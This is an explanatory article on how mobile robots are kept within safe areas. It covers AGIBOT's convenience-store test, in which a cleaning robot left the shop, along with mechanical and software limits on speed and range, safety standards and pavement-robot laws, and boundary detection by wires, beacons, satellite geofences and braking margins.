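AGIBOT ran a much larger and more public test in November 2026. For 24 hours, six of its G2 humanoids served customers, made coffee, filled shelves and cleared tables in a working convenience store in Shanghai, and the company livestreamed all of it. The robots completed 1,730 tasks, according to Gasgoo's *AgiBot's Convenience Store Test* (2026). Four of the six passed the company's assessment. The cleaning robot was one of the two that failed. It had cleared tables 128 times but had also gone out of the door.

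The G2 has a humanoid torso and arms on a wheeled base instead of legs, according to Łysoń (2026) in *Sześć humanoidów trafiło do sklepu*. He considers this a sensible choice for a shop with a level floor. The robot can also roll out to the street over the same floor that customers use.

The reports agree that the robot left but differ on why. TechSpot's *Six humanoid robots worked a 24-hour shift at a convenience store* (2026) says the robot found a full bin during the night shift, left its route and ran outside. 茶饮消息's *第一批打工的人形机器人，有的已经失业了* (2026), a Chinese trade article, says the robot went to look for another bin. Gasgoo does not mention a bin and attributes the exit to poor "positional stability", which suggests that the robot lost track of where it was.

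The remedy depends on which account is right. If the robot lost its place, it needs better localisation. If it went looking for a bin, its position estimate may have been accurate, and better localisation would only have helped it leave. In that case, its software lacked a rule to stop at the door. Gasgoo's assessment suggests the second account, since it lists poor respect for unstated boundaries among the common weaknesses of today's humanoids.

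The robots coped better with the obstacles that people had planned. Testers rearranged the shelves and blocked the aisles with people and boxes, and Łysoń reports that the machines could find their way round. A full bin is not unusual in a shop, and a survey of the surroundings would probably have listed it. But it led a robot to a place outside the test, where pedestrians and traffic would have created new situations. In 东方财富网's *机器人便利店24小时“打工” 具身智能求解落地真实场景* (2026), Ren Guanghui, vice-president of AGIBOT's Embodied Intelligence Research Center, names rare exceptions and adapting to other shops among the main technical hurdles that remain.

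One exit in one day is too little data to show how often this would happen. It is statistically consistent with an average anywhere from one exit in 40 days to more than five a day. Even at the lowest rate, a chain of 100 shops would have two or three stray robots a day. Łysoń adds that AGIBOT did not publish full, independently checked figures on how often people had to intervene, so there may have been other near misses.

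### When more mobility makes a robot safer

A robot that cannot climb a kerb can get stuck in the road. If a delivery robot rolls down a dropped kerb, crosses a street 7 m wide and finds a parked van blocking the ramp on the other side, it needs another 7 seconds to drive back at 1 m/s. In that time a car at 50 km/h covers 97 m. If the robot could climb the kerb, it could leave the road at once. Higher speed also helps, because a robot that crosses at 2 m/s spends half as long in front of the traffic.

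A short range can leave a robot in the wrong place too. If its owner relies on a small battery to keep it nearby, the robot may run out of charge in a doorway or on a crossing. A larger battery and a smaller permitted area leave it enough charge to get home.

Agility also helps a robot avoid people. Doubling the braking force halves the braking distance, from 56 cm to 28 cm at 1.5 m/s. A robot that can accelerate sideways at 2 m/s² can move half a metre out of someone's way in 0.7 seconds. Sidestepping works less well if the person dodges to the same side, and people find it easier to walk around a robot that stands still. Strong brakes and quick steering do not require a high top speed, so a designer can provide both and still limit the robot to walking pace.

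Some spare climbing ability makes a robot more predictable. A robot that can only just cross the edge of a mat may stall, slip or swing round, depending on its load and the state of the floor. One with larger wheels drives over the mat the same way every time.

Whether extra mobility makes a robot less predictable overall depends mainly on whether it opens up new places or improves the robot's movement in places where it has to be anyway. A hospital robot does all its work on level floors. Being able to climb kerbs would not help it deliver carts, but would add the street to the places its designers have to consider, so it would become less predictable overall. A pavement delivery robot has to deal with kerbs, cars and pedestrians whether it can climb or not. Climbing keeps it from getting stuck in the road, and the main new hazards are the front steps and station stairs it can now reach.

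The safest speed for a robot depends on the traffic around it. In a corridor or on a pavement, moving faster than the people there mostly reduces the time available to react. On a road crossing, the danger comes from faster vehicles, and a slow robot is exposed to them for longer. A robot that works in both places is better off with a separate speed limit for each, provided it can reliably detect which place it is in.

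## Which limits on movement are built into machines or required by rules?

A designer can limit a robot's movement through its motor, wheels, battery or cable, or through sensors that stop it. The owner can also put a solid barrier at the edge of its area. These methods fail in different ways, and laws and standards determine which of them a manufacturer has to use.

### Gears and speed monitors

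An electric motor's top speed is roughly proportional to the battery voltage, and the gearbox divides it by a fixed ratio. If the motor turns 3,000 times a minute on 24 V, a 40:1 gearbox and wheels with a radius of 10 cm give the robot a top speed of 0.79 m/s. Software cannot raise this limit, but a mechanic could raise it by half with a 36 V battery, if the electronics can handle the higher voltage, or by a fifth with wheels of 12 cm radius.

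A robot can also exceed the speed its gears allow if it rolls downhill with its motor disconnected. Many robots have a release that disconnects the motor so that staff can push them by hand. On a ramp with a slope of 1 in 12, a freely rolling robot with a rolling resistance of 2% of its weight accelerates at about 0.6 m/s². After 10 m it reaches 3.5 m/s, which is faster than the speed in the Swiss crash tests in which a child dummy suffered serious injuries. The usual remedy is a spring-applied brake that an electric current holds open, so that it engages when the power fails.

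Halving a robot's speed with lower gearing also doubles the force at its wheels, up to the limit of the tyres' grip. A robot slowed this way may therefore press harder on a person it has trapped against a wall, or push harder against a sill meant to stop it.

Safety-rated speed monitoring lets a manufacturer use a faster motor. Separate electronics measure the speed of the wheels, usually with two sensors that check each other, and apply the brakes if the robot exceeds its limit. Engineers rate how rarely such a system fails dangerously on a scale of performance levels from a to e. A level c system averages one to three dangerous failures per million hours of operation, and a level d system averages 0.1 to one. *Safety on Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021), a white paper from the German safety equipment maker Pilz, gives the minimum for driverless trucks as level c for detecting excess speed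 and level d for controlling the brakes and detecting people.

A fleet of 100 trucks that each run 5,000 hours a year accumulates 500,000 hours, during which its speed monitors could fail dangerously 1.5 times and still meet level c. Such a failure can cause harm only if a truck also goes too fast before somebody finds the fault. A monitor that works perfectly can also fail to detect a danger because it measures wheel speed rather than speed over the ground, so it reads zero if the brakes lock the wheels and the robot slides on a wet ramp.

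### Wheels, batteries and tethers

Small wheels stop a robot at a step, and low ground clearance can stop it at the top of a ramp, where its underside catches on the edge. A robot with a distance L between its axles needs a clearance of (L/2) · tan(θ/2) to cross the top of a ramp at an angle θ to the floor. If L is 60 cm and the slope is 1 in 12, the robot needs 1.25 cm, so it would get stuck with 1 cm of clearance but not with 2.5 cm.

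These limits last only until someone changes the floor or the wheels. If a builder lays a plank over a sill for a trolley, the robot can cross it too. If the robot keeps getting stuck at the gap in front of the lift, a technician may fit larger wheels, and nobody may consider that these could also get it over the sill at the main entrance.

Most indoor robots make many short trips, so a small battery does little to limit how far they could stray. A robot that drives 5 km a day on one charge, to destinations up to 100 m away, could also drive 5 km down the road. The designer can tighten the limit by having the robot recharge after every trip. A charge for 300 m would cover the 200 m round trip with some to spare, and a stray robot would stop within 300 m, but the robot would spend more of its day at the charger. Batteries also lose capacity with age and in the cold, so the designer has to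 start with more capacity than the job needs, which gives a new robot extra range.

A tether sets a firm limit on distance if the cable and its anchor can take the load. A cable that stretches by 10 cm as it stops a 50 kg robot moving at 1.5 m/s pulls with a peak force of about 1,100 N. A stiffer cable that stretches by only 1 cm pulls with about 11,000 N, which could tear out the anchor. Cables also trip people and catch on corners. In October 2011, Quince, a tracked robot inspecting a damaged reactor building at Fukushima, lost contact with its operators when its communication cable failed, and it remained inside.

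### Cliff sensors and raised edges

Most robot vacuum cleaners have cliff sensors, which shine infrared light at the floor from under the front edge and measure the reflection. If the reflection disappears, the software treats this as a drop and stops the wheels. The sensor must be far enough ahead of the wheels to leave room for braking. With a reaction time of 0.05 s and braking of 2 m/s², a vacuum cleaner moving at 0.3 m/s needs about 4 cm to stop. A hospital robot moving at 0.76 m/s would need 18 cm, so a sensor just in front of the wheels is adequate only for slow machines.

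Black carpet absorbs the infrared light from a robot's cliff sensors, so the robot may treat the carpet as a staircase and not cross it. Some owners solve this by taping over the sensors, which leaves the robot unprotected at real stairs. Robots with cliff sensors only at the front can also reverse over an edge.

Solid barriers work without sensors. A robot lawnmower normally stays on the lawn by detecting the signal from a boundary wire, but manufacturers do not rely on the wire alone where a crossing could be dangerous. The mower brand Robomow tells owners to add a fence or similar barrier at least 15 cm high where the lawn borders a swimming pool, a watercourse, a public road, a drop of more than 50 cm or a slope steeper than 10%. At least one other manufacturer sets the same minimum height beside water and roads. A wheel with a 12 cm radius is too small to climb a 15 cm vertical edge.

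Edging stops working when it slopes or has a gap. Soil, leaves or packed snow can turn it into a ramp, and somebody may leave the garden gate open. It also has to be tall enough for the machine. A legged robot such as Spot, which can climb 30 cm steps, would walk over a fence built for a mower.

### Limits in hardware and limits in software

A gearbox imposes the same top speed everywhere, although the safe speed varies by location. *Speed Maps* (2021) describes a software alternative for an office. The researchers coloured a floor plan by hand, using green for corridors, where the robot may speed up, and red for rooms and cubicles, where it must move slowly. They also marked blind corners red, with a yellow zone around each, and coloured everything else yellow. A second layer can change as the robot drives, for example to slow it down near people.

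A robot can finish a trip sooner with a speed map than with a gearbox that limits its speed everywhere. For example, a robot might have to cover 40 m of corridor and 10 m among desks, where the safe speed is 0.5 m/s. The trip takes 100 seconds if the gearbox limits the robot to 0.5 m/s throughout, but about 47 seconds if a speed map allows 1.5 m/s in the corridor.

The map works only if the robot locates itself correctly. If localisation places it in the corridor when it is among the desks, it will speed up there. The map's colours also go out of date when the company moves its cubicles. And one faulty software update can raise the speed limit on 100 robots overnight, whereas technicians would have to open every gearbox to change the gears. It therefore makes sense to set the maximum speed in the gears or in a safety-rated controller that ordinary updates cannot reach, and to use the map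 only to lower that limit.

Rules on robots treat some software changes as changes to the machine. In its guidance on service robots, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2019) tells manufacturers of robots with alterable software to specify the limits of use. Anyone who alters the software beyond those limits must do a new risk assessment. The EU's Machinery Regulation is stricter. The manufacturer must establish the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment, and neither operators nor the machine's own learning may change settings in a way that could create a hazard. The machine must also log new versions of its safety software.

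Hardware limits are sometimes easier to change than software limits. For example, an owner can disable a cliff sensor with a strip of tape but needs a password to edit a locked speed map.

### Standards for industrial trucks and mobile robots

A standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. In the EU, if the Official Journal lists a standard, authorities presume that a machine that complies with it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

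The main standard for mobile robots in factories and warehouses is ISO 3691-4, which covers driverless industrial trucks. The current second edition, *Industrial trucks — Safety requirements and verification*, was published in June 2023. It applies both to trucks that follow fixed routes and to robots that choose their own.

The standard limits a truck's speed according to whether it can detect people. TÜV Rheinland's *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021) reproduces part of the speed table from the first edition. A truck with working person detection and more than 50 cm of space on each side and ahead may drive at its rated speed, the maximum its manufacturer specifies. If the detection is muted, the limit is 0.3 m/s, and the area needs floor markings or extra warnings. Muting can be necessary where a truck picks up a load, because the sensors would otherwise react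 to the load or the rack.

A truck limited to 0.3 m/s takes almost seven seconds to reach someone standing 2 m ahead. That is plenty of time to move for a person who has noticed the truck, but the limit helps less if their back is turned. A loaded truck weighing 1,000 kg has only 45 J of kinetic energy at that speed, but its motor can keep pushing after contact because it receives no signal to stop.

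Pilz gives a limit of 1.2 m/s where a truck passes within 10 to 50 cm of a wall, again with extra warnings. In an example from its white paper, a person walks into a truck's aisle. If the person stands in the middle, the truck has to stop. If they stand to one side and there is still 50 cm free all round, the truck may drive past, perhaps at a lower speed. But if the truck can pass only by going closer than that to the wall, the factory has to classify that side of the aisle as a hazard zone, put up signs and accept the lower speed limit. Alternatively, the owner can have the truck stop for people and drive at full speed the rest of the time. The function that stops the truck has to be safety-rated, but the software that steers it round the person does not.

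Both speed limits come from accounts of the 2020 edition. ISO updated the annex on operating zones in 2023, so manufacturers need to check the figures against the current text. According to Pilz, the new edition sets conditions for higher speeds in "restricted zones", including a detailed hazard analysis.

According to *ISO 3691-4:2023*, a summary by the American standards institute ANSI, a driverless truck must stop if it exceeds its rated speed, and its brakes must engage if the power fails or if it loses control of its speed or steering. The brakes must also be able to stop the truck within the range at which it detects people. The older European standard, EN 1525, required only that the detector send a signal that could stop the truck. As TÜV Rheinland points out, the truck now has to stop before it touches a stationary person, so manufacturers have to test the sensor and the brakes together.

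TÜV Rheinland notes that the standard, which uses the word "stationary", does not cover people who approach the truck or step sideways into its path. With a reaction time of 0.5 s and braking of 2 m/s², a truck travelling at 1.5 m/s stops in 1.3 m, which takes 1.25 s. A person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers 2 m in that time, so the truck would have to detect them at 3.3 m to stop before they meet, compared with 1.3 m for a person standing still. TÜV Rheinland also observes that the standard sets no performance level for steering, although a steering fault, like a brake fault, can take a truck out of its lane.

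The United States has a separate standard for industrial mobile robots, ANSI R15.08. Part 1, published in 2020, is for manufacturers, and part 2, published in 2023, is for the companies that install the robots. The parts are separate because where a robot is installed can make it dangerous, even if it left the factory in good order. R15.08 also covers mobile robots with an arm, which take up more space when the arm reaches out.

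### The lawnmower standard

The standard for robot lawnmowers, IEC 60335-2-107, comes from the International Electrotechnical Commission. IEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2021) is the second edition, from 2017, with amendments from 2020 and 2021. It is unusually specific about what a mower must do at the edge of its area. The European version, CENELEC's *Safety of household and similar appliances* (2021), contains these requirements:

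| Situation | Requirement in automatic mode |
|---|---|
| The mower reaches the boundary | It may cross by no more than its own length |
| Somebody places it outside the working area | It must not operate more than 1 m from the boundary |
| It loses the signal that marks the area | It may travel no more than 1 m, and the blades must stop within 5 s |
| A lift or tilt sensor responds | The blades must stop within 2 s |
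| It hits an obstacle | The impact energy must not exceed 5 J |

The first row shows why manuals specify a fence as well as a wire. A mower 70 cm long can meet the standard and still end up entirely on the pavement or over the edge of a pool.

For lawns without a fence, Robomow requires the boundary wire to be at least 1.2 m from the water. If the mower loses the signal just as its front reaches the wire, it may roll another 1 m, which would leave it 20 cm from the water. But CENELEC allows 2 m when testers introduce a fault into the electronics, and a mower that rolled that far would end up in the pool. A 15 cm fence would stop the mower even if its electronics failed.

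The rule for lifting and tilting is one of the few in these standards that deals with displacement. If the mower tries to free itself after the sensor responds, it must move in a different direction with its blades stopped. Two seconds is long enough for a hand to reach the blades, so the sensor does not make it safe to pick up a running mower.

A mower may hit an obstacle with at most 5 J of energy, so heavier mowers must move more slowly. A 10 kg mower can hit an obstacle at 1 m/s and a 20 kg one at 0.7 m/s. The mower may push with up to 260 N during the first half second and 130 N after that. Its wheels must also stop before the blades reach the place where its front edge touched the obstacle. If the blades are 20 cm behind the front edge and the mower moves at 0.5 m/s, the wheels have 0.4 seconds to stop.

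### The EU Machinery Regulation

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) replaces its 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, a date corrected from 14 January. Until then, manufacturers follow the directive, which has no specific rules for autonomous mobile machines.

The regulation sets no maximum speed, weight or range. Besides the choice between an enclosed zone and devices that detect people and obstacles, its main new requirement for these machines is that manufacturers provide, where relevant, a function that sends information to a remote supervisor. The function must show completely and accurately where the machine is and what it is doing, and alert the supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations.

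The supervisor may only start or stop the machine remotely or send it to a safe position. Even then, they must be able to see the area, directly or through cameras, and the protective devices must be working. The machine must carry out its safety functions itself, even while following the supervisor's orders, so the supervisor cannot override the scanner to drive it through a crowd.

A machine must not be able to operate when its supervisory function is inactive. This is a strong form of containment, since a robot that moves out of radio range would have to stop. It could also stop a hospital robot in a lift, where the signal is often poor. The regulation does not specify how long a break in the connection may last, leaving that to manufacturers and future standards.

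It also does not specify how many machines one person may supervise. Suppose each robot needs help once every four hours, for three minutes at a time. A supervisor with 40 robots gets ten calls an hour and is busy half the time. Because calls come at random, about half of them arrive while the supervisor is helping another robot. The delay is a nuisance if a robot is stuck in a corridor, but a robot that has strayed onto a road may need help in less than three minutes.

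### Service robots and the people they pass

ISO 3691-4 gives no requirements for the extra hazards of trucks in public zones. For these, ISO refers readers to ISO 13482. The first edition of that standard, *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), covers "personal care robots", including robots that fetch things, wearable robots that support the body and robots that carry people. It does not apply to robots that travel faster than 20 km/h. That figure only limits the standard's scope. It would make a poor speed limit because a 50 kg robot at 20 km/h has about 770 J of kinetic energy, almost fourteen times as much as at walking pace.

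These robots share their space with people, so their safeguards have to be on board. Under the ISO guidance, a robot can respond to an approaching person by adjusting its speed to their distance and relative speed, rather than always stopping, provided its speed control is reliable enough. The guidance also makes the manufacturer fully responsible for the robot's autonomous decisions, as long as the owner uses it as intended.

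In *On the Safety of Mobile Robots Serving in Public Spaces*, Salvini, Paez-Granados and Billard argue that the 2014 edition cannot guarantee people's safety when robots work in public, because it implicitly assumes that public spaces have the same hazards as homes and offices. In particular, they say it lacks requirements to protect pedestrians and bystanders. In their related article on crowded areas, Salvini and colleagues use "pedestrians" and "bystanders" to mean lay people of any age and any physical or cognitive condition who happen to be near a robot.

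Safety measures that work for users may not work for bystanders. The owner of a household robot can read the manual, learn where the stop button is and keep the robot away from a frail relative, but a stranger in a station has done none of this and may not have seen the robot. Warnings and instructions, the last resort in the ranking of safety measures, hardly reach bystanders. ISO's guidance gives the critics some support, because its overview of robot types names a user for each type, such as a lay person, patient or worker, but has no category for passers-by.

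Many of the technical requirements, however, protect everyone. A scanner that slows the robot near people does so for strangers as well as for the robot's owner. The criticism is therefore strongest where safety depends on what people know or how they behave, as in a dense crowd or when children run up to the robot.

In June 2026, ISO still listed the second edition of ISO 13482 as a final draft that would replace the 2014 edition. *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, a page from the testing company Intertek, already calls it "EN ISO 13482:2026", so publication was at least close.

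The revision addresses the criticism only in part, judging by the draft that ISO put to a vote, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024). The draft extends the standard from personal care robots to service robots in general, including professional ones, so it fits an airport guide robot better than before. It also has sections on whether people notice the robot, limits to its operating space and localisation errors. Its list of main changes includes cybersecurity, travel in lifts, more detail on wearable robots and the removal of the clauses on robots that carry people, but doesn't mention bystanders or public spaces.

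The draft also leaves out much of what happens on a pavement. It has no requirements for robots in road traffic, and it leaves self-driving cargo transporters to a separate standard, IEC 63281-2-2. Its requirements would therefore not cover a crossing like the one in Tallinn, where a delivery robot made a bus brake sharply. The draft does not provide the new standard for public spaces that the critics asked for.

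### Speed and weight caps for pavement robots

Several governments have passed laws limiting the weight and speed of delivery robots on pavements, and anyone can check these limits with a scale and a stopwatch. The table gives the limits as each government first passed them and the kinetic energy of a robot at its maximum weight and speed. The last column uses the formula for a collision with a 15 kg child who is free to recoil.

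| Law | Maximum weight without cargo | Maximum speed on pavements | Kinetic energy | Energy passed to the child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia, 2017 | 50 lb (23 kg) | 10 mph (4.5 m/s) | 230 J | 90 J |
| Washington State, 2019 | 120 lb (54 kg) | 6 mph (2.7 m/s) | 200 J | 42 J |
| Pennsylvania, 2020 | 550 lb (249 kg) | 12 mph (5.4 m/s) | 3,600 J | 200 J |
| Japan, 2023 | no limit | 6 km/h (1.7 m/s) | depends on weight | at most 21 J |

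All four speed caps are above the 1.5 m/s maximum that Paez-Granados and Billard recommend for impacts, though Japan's is close. A robot at Pennsylvania's weight and speed limits has sixteen times as much kinetic energy as one at Virginia's, and cargo adds more because the weight caps apply to empty robots. These limits are only maximums, and many delivery robots drive at about walking pace.

Virginia and Washington allow almost the same kinetic energy, but Washington's heavier, slower robot would transfer less than half as much to the child. Japan limits the robot's dimensions but not its weight, and still has the lowest figure in the last column, because at 6 km/h even an extremely heavy robot can transfer only 21 J to a child who is free to recoil. A weight cap would help if the child had a wall behind them and could not recoil, because a 200 kg robot at that speed has about 280 J.

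## How does a ground robot find its boundary and stop before crossing it?

Where no wall or raised edge marks the limit, a robot has to work out where the boundary is and stop in time. Some robots detect a marker at the boundary, such as a buried wire or an infrared beam. Others calculate their own position and compare it with a line stored in memory. Markers take work to install, while an owner can redraw a stored line in seconds. However, a robot can keep within a stored line only as accurately as it can estimate its position.

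### The buried wire

A boundary wire is a loop of cable around a lawn. The charging station sends an alternating current through it, which creates a magnetic field that circles the wire. At any moment, the field points up on one side of the wire and down on the other. The changing field induces a voltage in a coil in the mower, and the sign of that voltage flips when the coil crosses the wire.

The mower cannot tell which side of the boundary it is on from the signal's sign alone, because the current reverses thousands of times a second and a reversed sine wave looks like the original half a cycle later. In *Electronic bordering system*, a patent now held by the mower maker Husqvarna, Bergvall and Petersson solve this by sending two frequencies, 8 kHz and 16 kHz, in a fixed time relation. To determine its side, the mower checks whether the 16 kHz signal is positive or negative each time the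 8 kHz signal rises through zero.

Inside the loop, the slow signal can be written as sin(ωt) and the fast one as sin(2ωt + φ). When the slow signal rises through zero, the fast one equals sin φ. Outside the loop both signals are reversed, so the slow one rises through zero half a cycle later. By then the fast signal has completed a full cycle, and its reversed value is −sin φ. As long as sin φ is not zero, the fast signal has opposite signs inside and outside the loop when the slow one rises through zero.

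An older solar-powered mower described in the patent measured only the strength of the field, which rises towards the wire from either side. If the mower slid over the wire, it still turned away from the strong field and so drove the wrong way. The strength also varies with the depth of the wire and iron in the soil, so the mower had to turn early and left an uncut strip up to several decimetres wide. A mower that uses two frequencies can cross the wire by about 30 cm, detect that it is outside and come back.

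Most faults in the boundary wire stop the mower. According to Robomow, a broken wire interrupts the signal, and the mower stops and shows an error until somebody repairs the wire. Husqvarna's *Outside work area* (2024) explains that connecting the wire to the wrong pin of the charging station swaps inside and outside, so the mower reports that it is outside while standing on the lawn.

Flower beds and ponds in the middle of a lawn are harder to wire correctly. Robomow's *Laying the lawn boundary wire* (2023) tells owners to run the wire from the edge to the bed, once around it, and back alongside itself. The two parallel stretches carry opposite currents, so their fields cancel and the mower can drive over them. If the loop runs the wrong way around the bed, the signal marks the lawn beside it as outside the boundary and the bed as inside. Robomow also recommends passages wider than 70 cm,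 since the wires on either side may otherwise interfere, and warns that a neighbour's mower may need a different frequency.

### Infrared and radio beacons

Some robot vacuum cleaners stop at an infrared beam that a small beacon shines across a doorway. The beam spreads into a cone, so a 10° beam is 35 cm wide after 2 m. Sprute, Tönnies and König point out in *Virtual Borders* (2017) that such beacons can block an area only along a straight line and that they consume power. Magnetic strips need no power and can follow a curve, but they have to stay on the floor.

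Radio beacons can support a boundary of any shape, because the robot uses them to calculate its position. *Robotic lawn mowing boundary determination*, a patent from the robot maker iRobot, describes a system that uses ultra-wideband radio, whose signals can pass through bushes. The mower measures how long a signal takes to travel between it and each beacon. Radio waves travel 30 cm in a nanosecond, so the travel time gives the distance, which places the mower somewhere on a circle around the beacon. Three circles normally fix its position. Because of measurement errors, they rarely meet at a single point, so the software finds the set of intersections that lie closest together and takes their centre.

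The owner can put the beacons anywhere, and they measure the distances between one another to create a map. A layout and its mirror image have the same distances, so the map could be reversed, which would make the mower turn the wrong way. To check for this, the mower drives forward 15 to 30 cm, turns left and drives forward again. If the map shows a right turn, the software flips the map.

To set the boundary, the owner pushes the mower around the edge of the lawn. The software divides the lawn into squares, for example 10 cm wide, and marks each square the mower passes over. Where the owner's path wobbles, the software keeps the outermost squares to maximise the area the mower can cut. This is sensible beside a hedge, but the inner edge of the path would be safer beside a pond.

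Ultra-wideband and satellite positions tend to be wrong in different ways. In *Assessing Localization Technologies for Pedestrian Collision Avoidance* (2026), ultra-wideband readings scattered around a pedestrian's true position, while satellite readings were steadier but shifted well away from it. A robot can average out scatter, but averaging doesn't correct a constant shift, and it adds delay. At 1 m/s, the average of one second's readings gives the robot's position half a second ago, 50 cm behind where it is now.

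### Zones on the robot's map

Indoor robots usually store their surroundings as a grid in which each cell is free or occupied. To create a forbidden zone, the software marks free cells as if they contained an obstacle, and the route planner routes around them. Nav2, a widely used open-source navigation program, gives each cell a value from 0 to 255, and a forbidden cell gets 254, the same as a wall.

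Chae, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Natural-Language to Nav2*, added forbidden zones to the map Nav2 uses to plan the whole route, but not to the smaller map it uses to steer from moment to moment. They note that the zones are therefore not hard limits on the robot's actual path. A robot that swerves around a person could cut across the corner of a zone. The zones did work well for directing traffic. In a simulated warehouse, marking a closed aisle in advance reduced the robot's average trip from 114 seconds to 86.

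Drawing a zone on a screen is quick but imprecise, because it is hard to match a point on the map to a point on a bare floor. Sprute and colleagues compared three ways of drawing the border in the room. Users could point a tablet at the floor and see the border in its camera picture, or lead the robot along the border with a printed marker or a laser pointer. In the laser method, which *This Far, No Further* (2017) explains in detail, the robot follows the red spot and records its path as the border. The user then turns the robot to face the side it should stay out of.

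Sprute and colleagues had fifteen people with little experience of robots each try to draw a boundary that would keep a robot off a 2 m by 1.25 m carpet. They scored each attempt by dividing the overlap between the drawn zone and the true zone by the total area the two covered. The average score was 65.5% with the marker, 66.4% with the laser and 68.5% with the tablet. The tablet was much faster, taking 40 seconds compared with 129 for the marker and 112 for the laser. A practised user scored about 85% with all three methods on ten other borders.

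If a user draws the zone too large by the same amount on every side, a score of 68.5% corresponds to an error of 16 cm, and 85% would correspond to about 6 cm on the same carpet. Errors of this size are small enough to protect a carpet from a mop but too large to keep a robot away from the top of a staircase. Some of the error came from the users and some from the position estimates of the robot or tablet. The tablet's borders were also consistently rotated because the researchers had made a small error when aligning its map with the robot's by hand.

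### Satellite geofences

Outdoors, a robot can compare its satellite position with a boundary stored as coordinates. *AI for Green Spaces* (2026), which describes a litter-collecting robot, gives the accuracy of ordinary GPS as 4.9 m in optimal conditions. Real-time kinematic positioning (RTK) can reduce the error to about 1 cm. A base station at a precisely known place compares its satellite position with its true one and sends the difference to the robot. This correction works because the satellite signals reach two receivers a few kilometres apart with nearly the same errors.

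The error grows slowly with distance from the base station. *ForVis* (2026), a study of drone flights in forests, quotes a horizontal accuracy for its receiver of 6 mm plus one millionth of that distance, or 1 cm at 4 km. This accuracy depends on a continuous stream of corrections. The small robot in *Emergent Control of Ant Learning Walks in a Mobile Robot* (2026) received them over the mobile phone network from a station 4 km away. Its position was accurate to centimetres with corrections and to between 0.5 and 2 m without them. *ForVis* reports interruptions under trees but could not establish whether leaves, reflected signals or a poor phone connection caused them.

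A base station's corrections cannot remove errors that arise next to the robot, because the same errors do not occur at the base station. A signal that bounces off a building near the robot travels further than a direct one, so the satellite appears too far away. According to *Mobile robot localization with GNSS multipath detection using pseudorange residuals* (2024), a reflection adds at most a few metres to the measured distance if the receiver also gets the direct signal. If the building blocks the direct signal and only the reflection arrives, the error can be tens of metres.

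Many outdoor robots use motion sensors to bridge gaps in the satellite signal. Dumberger, Edlinger and colleagues, in *Sensor fusion of IMU and GPS for geofencing*, built such a system for a motorway embankment mower. Trees and bridges block the signal there, and the worst outcome is that the machine drives onto the road. Their software estimates the distance travelled from acceleration measurements and combines this with GPS. An acceleration sensor can bridge only short gaps, because a constant error b in the acceleration becomes a position error of ½bt² after time t. With an error of 0.05 m/s², the estimated position is off by 10 cm after 2 seconds and 2.5 m after 10 seconds. Wheel sensors would drift less. Even if slipping on grass made them wrong by 5%, the estimate for a machine moving at 1 m/s would be off by only 50 cm after 10 seconds.

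In the first field test, on a meadow with some trees, GPS placed the machine about 30 m from its real position and outside the boundary, so it made an emergency stop before it had moved. When Dumberger and colleagues entered the correct position by hand, the geofence worked. They concluded that the system would probably need corrected satellite positions. The error was safe in this case, but a 30 m error in the opposite direction could make a machine on the motorway appear to be inside its boundary on the embankment.

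### Testing whether the robot is inside

Software usually stores a boundary as a polygon, a list of corners joined by straight edges. To check whether a point lies inside, it draws a ray from the point in any direction and counts how many edges the ray crosses. The point is inside if the count is odd and outside if it is even. This also works for awkward shapes such as a U-shaped building, where a ray from the left wing towards the right wing crosses three walls, and a ray in the same direction from the courtyard between them crosses two.

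The ray test shows only whether the robot is inside the boundary, so it detects a crossing after it has happened. Yu and Scheidegger (2025) note in *PCARNN-DCBF* that this is not enough to intervene in advance, so they use the signed distance, which is the distance to the nearest edge, positive inside the boundary and negative outside. A robot whose signed distance falls from 2 m to 1.5 m in half a second will cross the boundary in another 1.5 seconds unless it slows down or turns.

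The test also has to cover the whole footprint. With the largest cart on a T3 hospital robot, the corners are 69 cm from the centre. The software can move the boundary inwards by 69 cm and test only the centre. This is safe whichever way the robot faces, but it treats the cart as a circle 138 cm across. The software would not send it through a doorway 120 cm wide, although the cart is only 81 cm wide.

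In tight spaces, the software has to test the cart's actual rectangular footprint. Checking only the four corners can miss a narrow forbidden zone, such as one around a pillar, that reaches under the side of the cart between two corners. The software therefore also checks whether any edge of the footprint crosses any edge of the zone.

This test requires the robot's heading as well as its position. A heading error of 5° moves the cart's corner by 6 cm. The outdoor robot in *Obstacle-Aware Autonomous Coverage and Navigation for Outdoor Robots* (2026) carries two satellite antennas, and the direction from one to the other gives its heading even when the robot is still. It completed every planned route in five outdoor areas, but its developers left long satellite outages to future work.

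### The safety margin

A robot that brakes at the boundary will cross it. It has to start braking earlier, at a distance that covers the error e in its position estimate, the distance it travels during the delay t before the brakes engage, and its braking distance:

safety margin = e + vt + v²/2a

With a position error of 5 cm, a delay of 0.3 s and braking of 1 m/s², the margin is 0.85 m at 1 m/s and 2.65 m at 2 m/s. The next table uses the same delay and braking but also covers two larger errors, one for a robot that has lost its satellite corrections and one for a robot that never had any.

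| Position error | Margin at 0.5 m/s | Margin at 1 m/s | Margin at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 0.33 m | 0.85 m | 2.65 m |
| 2 m | 2.28 m | 2.80 m | 4.60 m |
| 4.9 m | 5.18 m | 5.70 m | 7.50 m |

Slowing down is the best way to reduce the margin when the position error is small, because the margin then depends mostly on speed, but it hardly helps when the error is several metres. On a square lawn 20 m wide, a robot moving at 1 m/s can use 84% of the area with a margin of 0.85 m, but only 18% with a margin of 5.70 m. A robot that loses its position corrections should therefore widen its margin at once, and may already be too close to the edge to continue.

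A robot can use more of its area if it slows down as it approaches the boundary. The highest safe speed at a distance d follows from solving the margin formula for v:

v = √(a²t² + 2a(d − e)) − at

With the same figures and a 5 cm error, a robot 50 cm from the boundary may move at 0.7 m/s. The iRobot patent uses a simpler version with two speeds, 0.5 m/s in the middle of the lawn and 0.15 m/s near the edge. Slowing down cuts the mower's margin from 33 cm to 11 cm if the other figures stay the same. The patent relates the two speeds to how often the mower updates its position and how quickly its motors respond.

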